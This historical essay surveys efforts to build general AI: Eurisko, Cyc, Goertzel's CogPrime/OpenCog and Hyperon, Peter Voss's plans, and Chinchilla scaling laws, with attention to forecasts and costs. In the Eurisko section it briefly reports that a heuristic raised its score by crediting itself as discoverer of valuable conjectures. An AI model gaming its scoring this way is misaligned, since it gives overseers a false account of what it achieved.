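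In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why AM had worked. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language close to mathematics, so a small change to a useful concept often gave another useful one. The same kind of change to a heuristic nearly always gave nonsense, so AM could not extend its own heuristics. Other researchers had trouble checking this account because Lenat had not published the code and had described many of the heuristics only vaguely.

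Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also create heuristics, in a language he designed for the purpose. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-war game Traveller. Most entrants brought about twenty large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. Eurisko won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat had gone through the results every morning and deleted bad heuristics, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. Some of the deletions were certainly necessary, because one heuristic reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared.

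Eurisko eventually stopped producing new ideas too. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they know a lot about unrelated things and can draw analogies between them. For example, a doctor who is stuck may compare an infection to an invading army and think of containing it.

### The more one knows, the more one can learn

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) sets out the hypothesis behind the new project, which aimed to solve two problems of expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supply for one field. The rules were laborious to enter, and the programs were brittle, meaning that they failed badly in situations their builders had not foreseen. A skin disease program given a description of a rusty car with reddish spots might diagnose measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, lists rules that would prevent this, such as "Inanimate objects don't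 get diseases".

Lenat and his co-authors thought a large store of knowledge would solve both problems. A program without a specific rule could fall back on general knowledge or an analogy. Entering knowledge would also get easier, because a new item usually resembles an old one, which a person can copy and edit. They wrote that "the more we know, the more we can learn", and that no existing AI system had tried to learn from a large initial body of knowledge.

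Reading was the most important case. In *CYC*, a progress report written ten years later, Lenat (1995) compares "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. Lenat argued that statistics about which words occur together could not settle this. A machine therefore needed common sense before it could read, but it could not get it by reading, since books leave out what everybody knows. He planned to "prime the pump" by hand with a million axioms, after which reading and machine learning would take over from the mid-1990s. By his own account, he and his colleague Mary Shepherd knew when they began in 1984 that they had little chance of success.

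### How Cyc answers a question

Cyc's developers write each piece of knowledge as a formula in a logical language called CycL. Here are four formulas in a simplified notation, with names invented for the example:

1. `(isa Ruth Surgeon)`: Ruth is a surgeon.
2. `(genls Surgeon Doctor)`: every surgeon is a doctor.
3. `(genls Doctor Person)`: every doctor is a person.
4. `(implies (isa ?X Person) (visible (NoseFn ?X)))`: if X is a person, X's nose is visible.

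The first three are facts and the fourth is a rule, adapted from one of Lenat's examples. If somebody asks whether Ruth's nose is visible, Cyc can work backwards from the question. Rule 4 gives the answer if Ruth is a person, so Cyc next checks whether she is. She is a surgeon by fact 1, and therefore a doctor by fact 2 and a person by fact 3. Cyc answers yes and can print the four lines as its justification.

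Rule 4 is false in the dark. Cyc therefore puts every assertion in a context, or *microtheory*, which is a group of assertions that share assumptions. Rule 4 belongs to an everyday context that assumes, among other things, that there is enough light. Another context describes total darkness and contains the assertion that nothing is visible. If somebody asks about Ruth's nose in that context, Cyc can import rule 4 only by adding the assumption about light as a condition. The rule then reads "if X is a person and there is enough light, X's nose is visible". The added condition fails, so the rule doesn't apply, and it follows from the assertion about darkness that her nose isn't visible. Similarly, vampires can exist in one context without existing in all the others.

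Most assertions in Cyc hold only by default. Each originally carried a number for its certainty, but dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and the results became unmanageable. The developers replaced the numbers with statements such as "A is less likely than B". When arguments conflict, Cyc collects those for and against an answer and compares them.

### Forecasts from 1985 to 2016

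The first plan was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind, by 1988, and then about 30,000 by 1993, mostly by copying and editing. The team soon switched from encoding what the articles said to encoding the common sense their writers had taken for granted. Lenat still planned for the machine to take over the work from people, but the date kept changing.

| Year | What Lenat expected | What happened |
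|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A large knowledge base within a decade | About a million hand-made axioms by 1995 |
| 1989–90 | The pump primed by 1995; around 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | People still entered the knowledge in 1995, and few computers ever ran Cyc |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years | In 2006, about half the sentences that Cyc gathered automatically were correct |
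| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 with help from the public; everything that humanity knows by 2011, then its own experiments | About 15 million assertions in 2015 |

Lenat met the forecast in the first row. His team wrote, roughly on time, the million axioms he had called a critical mass. Reading and learning were supposed to follow, but they did not.

For the 2001 plan, Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc and later put a game online in which players judged whether statements were true. Neither brought in close to the numbers Lenat expected, and the company withdrew OpenCyc in 2017. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use after 31 years. Lenat spoke of its "doneness" and said that most of what remained to add was in specialist fields such as finance or oncology. By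 then "done" meant that Cyc was ready to sell, although it was not learning on its own and still showed no sign of doing so in 2025.

### How much knowledge, labour and money

The early figures are the most reliable. Lenat reported in 1995 that the project had taken 100 person-years and produced about a million hand-written axioms, using about 100,000 concepts. *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 obituary of the project, gives totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Those 2,000 person-years are about two-thirds of what Turing's plan for writing an adult mind by hand would have taken, with sixty people working for fifty years.

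Liu's totals are probably right to within a factor of about two, but they come mostly from statements by Lenat and Cycorp, and no outsider has published an audit. The money and labour figures are at least plausible together, since they work out to $100,000 per person-year. The number of rules is harder to interpret. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes a team "painstakingly" writing tens of millions of rules. Lenat estimated elsewhere that one rule took about 80 minutes, including discussion and testing. At that rate, with 2,000 working hours in a year, 30 million rules would have taken 20,000 person-years, ten times the reported effort. Most of the 30 million must therefore have been much simpler than the rules he had in mind, or have come from partly automatic methods.

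Lenat called the exact number a red herring. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995. Instead of writing up to a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons", the team wrote a single assertion that two occupations are normally separate unless one is a kind of the other. A well-organised knowledge base can therefore be smaller than a badly organised one that holds the same knowledge.

### Why the handover never came

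Lenat usually answered that Cyc still needed more knowledge, but the amount it needed kept growing. The original plan put the critical mass at a million axioms. In 1991, Cyc's reading was expected to overtake hand entry at ten million facts, in 1994 or 1995. In 2015, with about 15 million assertions, Lenat thought the hand-built foundation was 95% complete. Cyc had passed 25 million by 2021, and people were still entering knowledge by hand. Each increase without a result makes it less plausible that Cyc only needed more knowledge, though the threshold could always be higher.

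A second explanation is that ordinary language does not translate easily into logic. Lenat and colleagues met this difficulty in the first year, when an encyclopedia article said that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. They found six possible meanings, including that the wings are small in centimetres, small next to those of other water birds, or small next to the rest of the grebe's body. The article meant that the wings are small for the bird's size by the standard of other water birds. Each meaning needed its own relation in Cyc, and a person had to pick the right one, as well as the right context, or microtheory. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, and choosing the right one could take a trained person several minutes.

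Errors of this kind are hard to foresee. Cyc once answered that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue must roughly keep its shape.

Inference was also slow. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, concede that if a logic can express anything one can say in English, a program that reasons in it runs "much too slowly". Most designers choose a simpler logic, but Cyc's developers kept the expressive one and gave up completeness, so Cyc may miss conclusions that follow from what it contains. They also wrote special reasoning programs for common types of problem, which are fast but narrow. There were two kinds in 1986, twenty by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2007 the developers noticed that Cyc ran faster with its most general reasoner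 switched off, and by 2010 they had turned it off permanently. Lenat and Marcus describe the result as reasoning in real time. If they are right, slow inference did not stop Cyc in its later years, though speeding it up took still more work by hand.

The last explanation is that Cyc's growth never became self-sustaining. Suppose each batch of knowledge lets a machine collect another batch 30% as large, and so on. The total then levels off at about 1.4 times what people wrote in. Growth sustains itself only if each batch brings in at least as much again. Lenat assumed that Cyc would pass this point, but he had no measurements showing that it was close. In 2006, half of the automatically gathered sentences were wrong, so a person had to check all of them, and the amount Cyc could absorb still depended on the number of people checking. Cycorp was still checking each new axiom by hand in 2023.

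The most likely main cause seems to be translation from English, which the whole plan depended on and which never worked well enough to run unsupervised. Cyc ended with about thirty times as much common sense as Lenat had first asked for, which weakens the possible defence that reading requires common sense and Cyc read poorly only because it had too little. The evidence can't settle the matter completely, because Cycorp published no systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do and did not enter it in public benchmarks. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, researchers who favour explicit knowledge, complained in 2015 that an outsider could hardly tell what the project had accomplished.

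### Paying customers and a late proposal

Cyc's defenders point out that Cycorp stayed in business for three decades. According to Lenat, it was profitable throughout and never took on debt. About half its early income came from the US government, including intelligence work, and since about 2016 it has relied on commercial contracts. Its customers have included the drug company Glaxo, the bank Goldman Sachs and the hospital group Cleveland Clinic. It was still operating as a software business in 2025.

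The Cleveland Clinic system provides the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful. Doctors typed requests such as "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve", picked the right interpretation from fragments that Cyc offered, and received a list of cases. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were already there. If this is accurate, much of the earlier work carried over to a new field, as it did not with ordinary expert systems. But the figures are the company's own, and nobody has published a comparison with a system built for the hospital alone. Some former employees, writing on an internet forum, suspected that simpler software could have given customers most of the benefit. The doctors also confirmed the meaning of each request, so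 the system did not have to understand free text on its own.

In July 2023, a month before Lenat died, he and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explaining its reasoning and revising its beliefs when new information arrives. They argue that language models produce plausible text that may not be correct. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. This example is little guide to later models. In their plan, a language model would translate between English and CycL and suggest new rules, while Cyc would check the model's claims and show the reasoning step by step.

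The plan has some appeal because each system would do what the other does badly. It also reverses Lenat's original argument. In 1984 he said that machines could not read until people gave them common sense. By 2023 he hoped that a system without any hand-written common sense would do the reading for Cyc.

Other assessments after Lenat's death were sympathetic but did not claim that Cyc had worked. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus did not expect anyone to replace language models with Cyc, but thought that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". Wolfram, who develops software for computation, wrote in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he had never managed to use Cyc himself. He called it a "magnificent experiment" and thought it had shown the need for more than logic.

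### Half of the hypothesis

Lenat claimed that broad knowledge makes a system flexible, and that people would have to enter the first large part of that knowledge by hand. Large language models support the first claim. They hold a lot of information about almost every subject, and they are much less brittle than the expert systems of the 1980s. After their main training they can often learn a new task from a few examples, which fits the idea that a system with more knowledge learns more easily. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson used Cyc to argue that content matters more than architecture.

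The second claim now looks wrong. Language models acquire nearly all their content from training on web text. They can identify who feared violence in the sentence about the police, which Lenat thought no statistical method could do. He was right that writers seldom state the obvious, but he underestimated how much of it a system could infer from what they do write. For example, few people would write that a dropped glass falls, but a system can infer it from the many descriptions of picking up the pieces.

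Cyc can list the assertions it used to derive any answer, along with their sources, so someone who finds a mistake can correct the specific assertion. A language model, whose knowledge is spread over billions of parameters, provides no such record, and the explanation it generates for an answer may not describe how it produced that answer.

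## CogPrime and OpenCog: a recipe with a price and a date

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who moved into AI, thought it absurd to enter by hand all the knowledge that human-like thinking requires. His design, CogPrime, combines several learning methods that share one store of knowledge, most of which would come from experience and teaching. He had been refining the design since about 1996. In October 2010, just after he and his co-authors finished a 900-page book about it, he wrote that he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine". He thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that his colleagues had the necessary skills, but they lacked money, and he specified how much they needed.

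### Thirty-three people for five years

Goertzel listed the smallest team that he thought could make reasonably fast progress.

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| AI development | 10 |
| Making the software run efficiently on many machines | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Virtual world | 5 |
| System administration, testing, project management, documentation | 5 |
| Coordination (Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin) and business | 3 |

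At about $130,000 per person, including overheads, salaries came to $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office raised the total to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He put the price at about $35 million in Silicon Valley, and at $10 million to $13 million outside the United States, such as in Brazil or China. The plan amounts to 165 person-years, about a twelfth of the labour that went into Cyc.

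For $25 million, Goertzel expected an "AGI toddler", a robot or a character in a virtual world that could respond sensibly to a request such as "Build me something surprising out of blocks". He bet on five years but allowed for anything from three to eight. People would then teach the toddler and study it. He thought the step from there to a machine that does a scientist's work might not take much longer, but he gave no budget for it, so the cost of AGI itself was still unknown.

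Goertzel also wrote that he could be wrong. Several research problems remained, each about the size of a doctoral thesis, and he relied on his experience in judging them solvable. He argued mainly that all the parts were very likely to work roughly as expected, and that if they did, the whole system should reach human-level AGI. He wrote that the book treated various components formally and in detail, and gave a "qualitative argument" for the whole. So he had much better support for the separate parts than for the claim that they would work together.

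### One graph and several ways of working on it

CogPrime was to run on OpenCog, an open-source program. Its store of knowledge, the Atomspace, is a graph made of nodes and links. A node can stand for Tom or for cats, and a link between them can record that Tom is a cat. A link can also point to another link, so the graph can record that Ruth believes that Tom is a cat. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, an introduction to the newest version of the software, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) list the main processes that work on this graph, including logical reasoning, evolutionary program learning, attention allocation and pattern mining, which looks for recurring structures.

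The logic deals in probabilities. Suppose a robot wants to know whether an orange will hold up a block, and nobody has ever put a block on an orange. The robot has found that round things hold a block 5% of the time and other things 95% of the time, and that 95% of the oranges it has seen were round. It can then calculate

$$P(\text{holds}\mid\text{orange}) = 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

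The first product covers round oranges and the second covers the rest. The calculation assumes that once the robot knows an object's shape, learning that it is an orange makes no difference. Each probability also has a number for the amount of evidence behind it, so nineteen failures in twenty trials count for more than a single failure. People had to make up Cyc's certainty numbers, but CogPrime could estimate its own from experience.

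Evolutionary program learning searches for programs that can perform a task. It starts with a population of short programs, scores each on the task, keeps the best, and changes and combines those to produce new ones. Attention allocation selects what the other processes work on. Each item in the graph has an importance value, which rises when the item proves useful and otherwise fades. The system needs something like this because a million facts form a trillion ordered pairs, which is too many to run the logic on every pair.

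Goertzel calls the way these processes should help one another *cognitive synergy*. He and his colleagues took the idea from the brain, which has separate kinds of memory for facts, skills and sensory impressions. On their account, when the brain gets stuck on a problem in one kind of memory, it translates the problem into another kind, where a different learning method can work on it.

### Two parts and a box of blocks

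Here is an invented example of how the logic and the program learner could help each other. A robot must build a tower of five objects from a box of ten, five of which are round. Only one selection and order meets the goal. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 possibilities, and each trial takes 20 seconds, so trying them all takes a week. An evolutionary search could do better by building on partial successes, but it can't identify them if every failed tower gets the same score.

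The program learner's first few dozen failures give the logic evidence it lacked. The graph records that objects keep falling off round ones, and the logic infers that a round object can only go on top. Four of the five other objects must then fill the lower places, which leaves 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 720 possibilities and rules out nearly 98% of the search. The robot can try all 720 in four hours. The inference also applies to round objects that the robot has never touched.

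The same connection can do harm. A cylinder is round in one sense, but it supports a block well when it stands on end. If the logic classes cylinders with balls, and the right tower has a cylinder near the bottom, the search will never find that tower. The robot would also finish sooner without the logic if the logic had to examine each of the 30,240 possibilities separately and took 25 seconds over each. So two parts that work well alone can make each other better or worse, depending on how they describe objects and how long they take. Somebody has to get these details right for every pair of parts that interact.

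### What 40% of the parts can do

Goertzel estimated in 2010 that his teams had implemented about 40% of CogPrime, depending on the measure. He warned that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a whole brain's abilities. Part of his reason was that his company, Novamente, had paid for much of the programming through work for customers and, apart from the core infrastructure, had mostly built the parts those customers needed.

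The other reason is that an ability that depends on several parts doesn't work until all of them are built. Suppose a design has 20 parts of equal size and a team has built 8. The team can run 28 of the 190 possible pairs of parts (15%) and 56 of the 1,140 possible groups of three (5%). If a typical task needs five parts, chosen at random, the team has built all five for about one task in 277.

By this arithmetic, a partial system may perform just as badly whether or not the complete one would work. It would therefore be unfair to judge the design by a partial system's poor performance, but this also leaves the design without most of the evidence in its favour.

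### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel had already had a chance to build the system with a large team. His first company, later named Webmind, began with seed money from the family of one of its six founders. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalls that the money would last only about three months. To survive, the founders planned to use pieces of the unfinished AI program to predict financial markets from the news. A newspaper article attracted wealthy readers, a friend made a loan, and venture capital followed. One venture capitalist recommended the company to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", since even a failure would make a good story. Goertzel thought few of the early investors understood how powerful the software might become or how hard the task was.

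At its peak, Webmind Inc.'s AI team had 50 scientists and engineers on four continents, according to *Webmind*, Goertzel's (2001) article about the design. He found that real machine intelligence was taking longer than he had projected. His design came from theoretical academic work, he had never run a large software project, and turning the theory into a usable program meant solving many hard engineering problems. When the internet boom ended, the company ran out of money, and it closed on 2 April 2001 with its AI program still incomplete. It reported using the program only indirectly in its products, for example to generate rules that a search system then used to index documents.

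Goertzel (2001) wrote that several dozen of the AI staff were still working without pay that April while he looked for new investors. In his boldest forecast, made the same month, he said that with funding the team could finish a first version in 9 to 24 months. It would know what it was, converse intelligently and learn from experience, and a couple of years later it would be able to rewrite its own code. Goertzel also wrote that the mapping from the mind's structures to the program's was now "crystal clear". He had no test of the program's general intelligence, and he thought nobody could begin to make one until many intelligent programs of the same type existed.

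The next company, Novamente, reorganised the system around the Atomspace. The New Atlantis (2009) reports that at that year's Singularity Summit, Goertzel recalled a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said that seven years were left. (The Singularity is a hoped-for or feared period in which machines smarter than people transform the world very quickly.) He repeated the talk's caveat that it would take ten years if people really tried, and ended by asking for money and programmers. In an online discussion after OpenCog's release, he thought it reasonably likely that the same design could produce a human-level AGI within 3 to 10 years.

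| Year | Forecast | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A conversing, learning program in 9 to 24 months | New funding for the Webmind team | No such program |
| 2006 | A positive Singularity in ten years | People really try | None by 2016 |
| 2010 | An AGI toddler in about five years | $5 million a year | No toddler by 2015 |

Novamente never had as much funding as Webmind. It produced research papers and, according to Goertzel and colleagues, some limited practical uses, mostly in language processing and signal analysis. It also put AI-controlled dogs into a virtual world. In 2008 the company released large parts of its code as OpenCog, with seed funding from itself and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. By October 2010 graduate students at Xiamen University in China were using OpenCog to control robots, and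 Goertzel expected enough money to employ a handful of people for two years, far less than it would take to employ 33 people for five years.

In December 2017 SingularityNET, an organisation Goertzel co-founded to run an online marketplace for AI services, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. This was more than the $25 million he had asked for, but it came seven years later and also had to pay for the marketplace, so it did not fund the 2010 plan as he had described it.

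By about 2020 OpenCog's developers had decided to rebuild the software almost from scratch, as OpenCog Hyperon. Goertzel and colleagues give scale and ease of use as the reasons. When two developers connected OpenCog to a neural network library, OpenCog ran much slower than the networks. Hyperon has a new programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are themselves pieces of the graph, so the system can in principle inspect and rewrite them. Goertzel admitted the irony, having long believed that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages because some had spent thirty years on the language and never got to AGI.

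The rebuilding matters for the 2010 claim because Goertzel wrote then that OpenCog could support the project. The five infrastructure programmers in his budget might have found and fixed its limits within a year or two. They might also have decided they had to start again, and then a good part of the $25 million would have been spent on replacing the framework.

### *Dreams of AI Design*

Yudkowsky (2008) doubted that designs of this general kind were designs at all. His essay *Dreams of AI Design*, published on 27 August 2008, does not mention Goertzel, but it attacks AI designs made of boxes with meaningful labels and arrows between them. McDermott had complained about flattering names, and Yudkowsky went further by trying to explain why such labels fool the designer as well as the reader.

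His explanation is that people understand words such as "contemplative" by imagining themselves in that state. Aristotle thought that the brain cools the blood, making people calmer and more contemplative. Someone who accepts this can feel that they understand contemplation, and might even propose cooling a computer to make it wiser. But they can still predict what a contemplative machine would do only by imagining being one. Replacing "cool blood" with "lots of neurons" and drawing an arrow labelled "emergence" does not help, because the designer's own brain is still making the prediction, and nobody can put that part into the computer.

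For Yudkowsky, a real design step replaces a mental word with a procedure that has nothing mental in it. A programmer can't implement "a good chess move is one that helps you win", but can implement a search tree, which works through each side's possible moves and replies. In another of his examples, someone hears a burglar alarm and suspects a burglary, but drops the suspicion on learning that there was a small earthquake. Unlike general talk about causes, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on conditional independence helps people program this inference, because it specifies when evidence for one explanation should weaken another.

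Much of CogPrime passes this test. The calculation about oranges is a procedure, and so is evolutionary program learning. "Attention" is a flattering name for a definite scheme that raises and lowers importance values. The objection is strongest against cognitive synergy. Goertzel and his colleagues explain it by pointing to what the brain does when it gets stuck, whereas *Dreams of AI Design* advises investors to ask for an explanation that does not point to people. A designer would need to specify how to translate a problem from one kind of memory to another, when to do so, and how much time it should save.

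The essay is less convincing as a guide to which projects will fail. Yudkowsky includes people who make a massively parallel neural network "just like the human brain" among the builders who are shocked when "nothing much happens". Four years after the essay, AlexNet, a network of this broad kind, succeeded with features nobody had specified. Its makers met Yudkowsky's standard for learning, since they had an exact procedure, backpropagation, but they did not need to meet it for vision.

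### A forecast that depends on money

Goertzel defended his record in the online discussion where he estimated 3 to 10 years. He said that, as far as he could recall, every forecast for his own work had assumed adequate funding. Webmind had been well funded only briefly, and Novamente and OpenCog never had been. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the design was adequate, and that with luck and care $1.5 million a year might bring amazing results in as little as three years. He had no mathematical proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation of the dates. He would still consider the work worthwhile if his estimate turned out wrong by a factor of five, but at a factor of ten he would seriously consider another approach, such as brain scanning.

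The defence is logically sound, because a forecast of what $25 million would achieve is not refuted when nobody provides the money. But the forecast can't count as a success either, and a forecaster whose condition is never met learns little about his own accuracy. Even with adequate funding, it would take thirty years to discover that the optimistic end of the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

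Webmind is the closest thing to a test of Goertzel's 2010 plan. Its AI team worked for about three years and was larger at its peak than the team he asked for in 2010. Even if all 50 people had been there from the start, they would have put in 150 person-years, compared with 165 in the later plan. They did not complete the program, which is some evidence that money and staff were not the only things missing. But in 1998 the design was younger, the computers were weaker, and the founders kept stopping to raise money and build products. In 2001 Goertzel called the hardware of the day barely adequate, and he later judged that the technology of the time had been inadequate for a system like Webmind. The evidence should lower confidence in the 2010 plan somewhat, but it does not rule the plan out.

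A much cheaper experiment could have tested cognitive synergy. In the tower example, a team could give the robot a fixed set of puzzles and run it four times: with neither the logic nor the program learner, with each alone, and with both. Suppose it solves 10 puzzles in an hour with neither, 14 with the logic, 30 with the program learner and 60 with both. The separate gains are 4 and 20, so without synergy it should solve 34 with both. Synergy accounts for the other 26. If it solved only 25 with both, the parts would be interfering with each other.

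Testing every combination of three parts in this way takes eight runs, which is still manageable. Twenty parts would take more than a million, though a team could begin with the 190 pairs. Goertzel had 40% of the parts in 2010, so he could have tested some combinations without the $25 million. A good result would also have helped with what he called a chicken-and-egg problem. Rich people he spoke to wanted more confidence that the project would succeed, and he thought that only an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration as striking as the first satellite, would give it to them. He could not build one without their money. Published measurements of synergy would have been less striking, but he could have afforded to produce them.

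A test with 8 parts, or even 19, might show nothing, because the abilities that matter might appear only when all the parts are present. If so, nobody could check the design cheaply, and funders would have to pay for the whole system based on a qualitative argument.

### The 2026 version

Goertzel has since answered this objection. At a conference in San Francisco in the summer of 2026, he met many people who were asking AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, to download research papers, including some of his, and combine them into an AGI. In his essay *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that August, he saw the beginnings of a workable approach in this, but not if the agents combined everything at once.

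He worries most about the gap between a component that works in a small test and one that works at full scale. Closing it, he writes, always involves adjusting the algorithm, rethinking how it represents knowledge and changing how it communicates with neighbouring components. Doing this blindly for dozens of components at once becomes an "intractable global optimization problem". The tower puzzle illustrates how such a gap can arise. With 20 objects in the box, half of them round, there are about 1.9 million possible towers. The rule about round objects cuts these to 80,640, but trying them all would still take nearly 19 days. Both parts work exactly as they did in the small demonstration, which took an afternoon, but the method is now impractical.

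Goertzel therefore proposes to add one mechanism at a time. A group starts with a working system, measures it, adds a mechanism, adjusts it, and measures again under the same conditions. The group then keeps the mechanism, sets it aside or rejects it. He writes that there is "no one canonical recipe" for building a mind from a set of papers and prototypes. A team that starts with memory may find different synergies from one that starts with reasoning, so he wants many groups to try different orders and borrow each other's best pieces. The list of mechanisms has changed less than the method, and still includes probabilistic logic, evolutionary program learning and an economy of attention.

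He grants that emergence might make performance jump only when all 20 mechanisms work together, and not with any 19. But he expects adding a good mechanism to improve many measurements immediately, even if it makes a few others slightly worse. That was probably also true in 2010 if it is true now, so the 40% of CogPrime that existed then should have shown measurable gains from its parts. If his expectation is wrong, the new method will reject mechanisms that the finished system needs.

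The method requires a set of tests, and while working out the plan with colleagues, Goertzel noticed that they did not yet have one. He tried to invent some simple, elegant tests and failed. The planned collection has ten parts, including a maze, a garden for robots, a software repository and a virtual science laboratory. Some of the details are good. For example, if an agent gets lost in the maze, the testers can give it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, the fault was in its own map, and if it doesn't, the fault is probably in its planning. The suite would also extend the factorial comparison in the tower example, which used four runs, to three mechanisms. But 25 years after Goertzel wrote that Webmind had no IQ test, his teams still had no agreed way to tell whether a change had brought the system closer to general intelligence.

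The current software also relies on agents called OmegaClaws, a kind of system that CogPrime did not include. Each is a language model connected to Hyperon's graph. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that architectures centred on such models would not reach human-level AGI. The team now plans to move control from the language model to the graph step by step. Goertzel says the process could stall and is not guaranteed to reach human-level AGI, though he also expects a "striking explosion in traction and capability" within three to twelve months.

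### Peter Voss and fifty more people

In a 2001 article, Goertzel quotes Peter Voss, an entrepreneur with AGI plans of his own, on why so few people were succeeding. Voss thought that 80% of people in AI did not believe in general intelligence, that 80% of the rest thought it impossible or very distant, that 80% of those left worked on narrow problems for other reasons, and that 80% of the remainder had the wrong conceptual framework. This leaves about one in 600 with the right ideas, and Voss said that nearly all of these people lacked the resources.

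Voss now makes a claim much like Goertzel's of 2010. His company returned to AGI work in late 2024 after years of selling software for call centres. Voss says in *The Secret is Out* that adding about 50 people to its staff of 12 would let it reach adult-level general intelligence in 18 to 24 months. That comes to between 93 and 124 person-years, less than Goertzel asked for to reach the level of a toddler. The system is supposed to run on a single ordinary computer and learn without backpropagation, through lessons that roughly follow a child's development from the age of three.

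Both men say commercial work pulled them away from AGI. Novamente built what its customers needed. Voss's company added many hand-written rules to make its product reliable, and later had to remove them. That product has earned more than $100 million in revenue, so a lack of customers was not the obstacle, but selling call centre software does not test an AGI design.

Voss is more confident than Goertzel was. Goertzel listed unsolved research problems, while Voss sees no fundamental theoretical or technical issues and expects extra staff to solve the remaining engineering problems. He says the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old after less than ten person-years of work. Voss checks each stage with the company's own tests and standard cognitive tests, but he gives no scores. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the system reasons like a four-year-old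 or has only mastered the lessons his team wrote for it.

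## Language models and the scaling recipe

By 2020 researchers at OpenAI could offer investors a measured relation between spending and results, which Goertzel and Voss could not. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had trained language models of many sizes and found that the models' error in predicting text fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew. This suggested a short recipe, which was to train a transformer to predict the next word and scale up all three. A transformer is a type of network, introduced in 2017, in which each position in a text can draw on all the earlier ones. No earlier recipe for general intelligence has delivered nearly as much. But the systems of 2026 also have several parts that the recipe left out, so it accounts for only part of their success.

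### Next-word prediction

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Its *loss* on the actual next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If "whistle" follows "The referee blew the", a model that gave it a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22, while one that gave it 5% has a loss of 3.00. In a stage called *pretraining*, backpropagation adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over billions or trillions of tokens.

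Unlike AlexNet's photographs, text needs no human labels, because the right answer is the next token. It also covers almost every subject people write about. A network needs a great deal of knowledge to reach a low loss. To predict what follows "seven times eight is", the network must have memorised the product or learned to multiply, and to predict the last page of a detective story, it helps to have worked out who did it.

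### The Chinchilla law

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as parameters, data and compute grow. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

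*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by using a finite network, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must be trained on less text.

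The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The original margins of error were suspiciously narrow, since they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding added to the error, because shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

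| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

### One budget, two models

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. With the corrected constants, Gopher's parameter term is 482.01 / (280 billion)^0.3478 = 482.01 / 9,579 = 0.0503. The same method gives the other terms.

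| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| *E* | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Parameter term | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Data term | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

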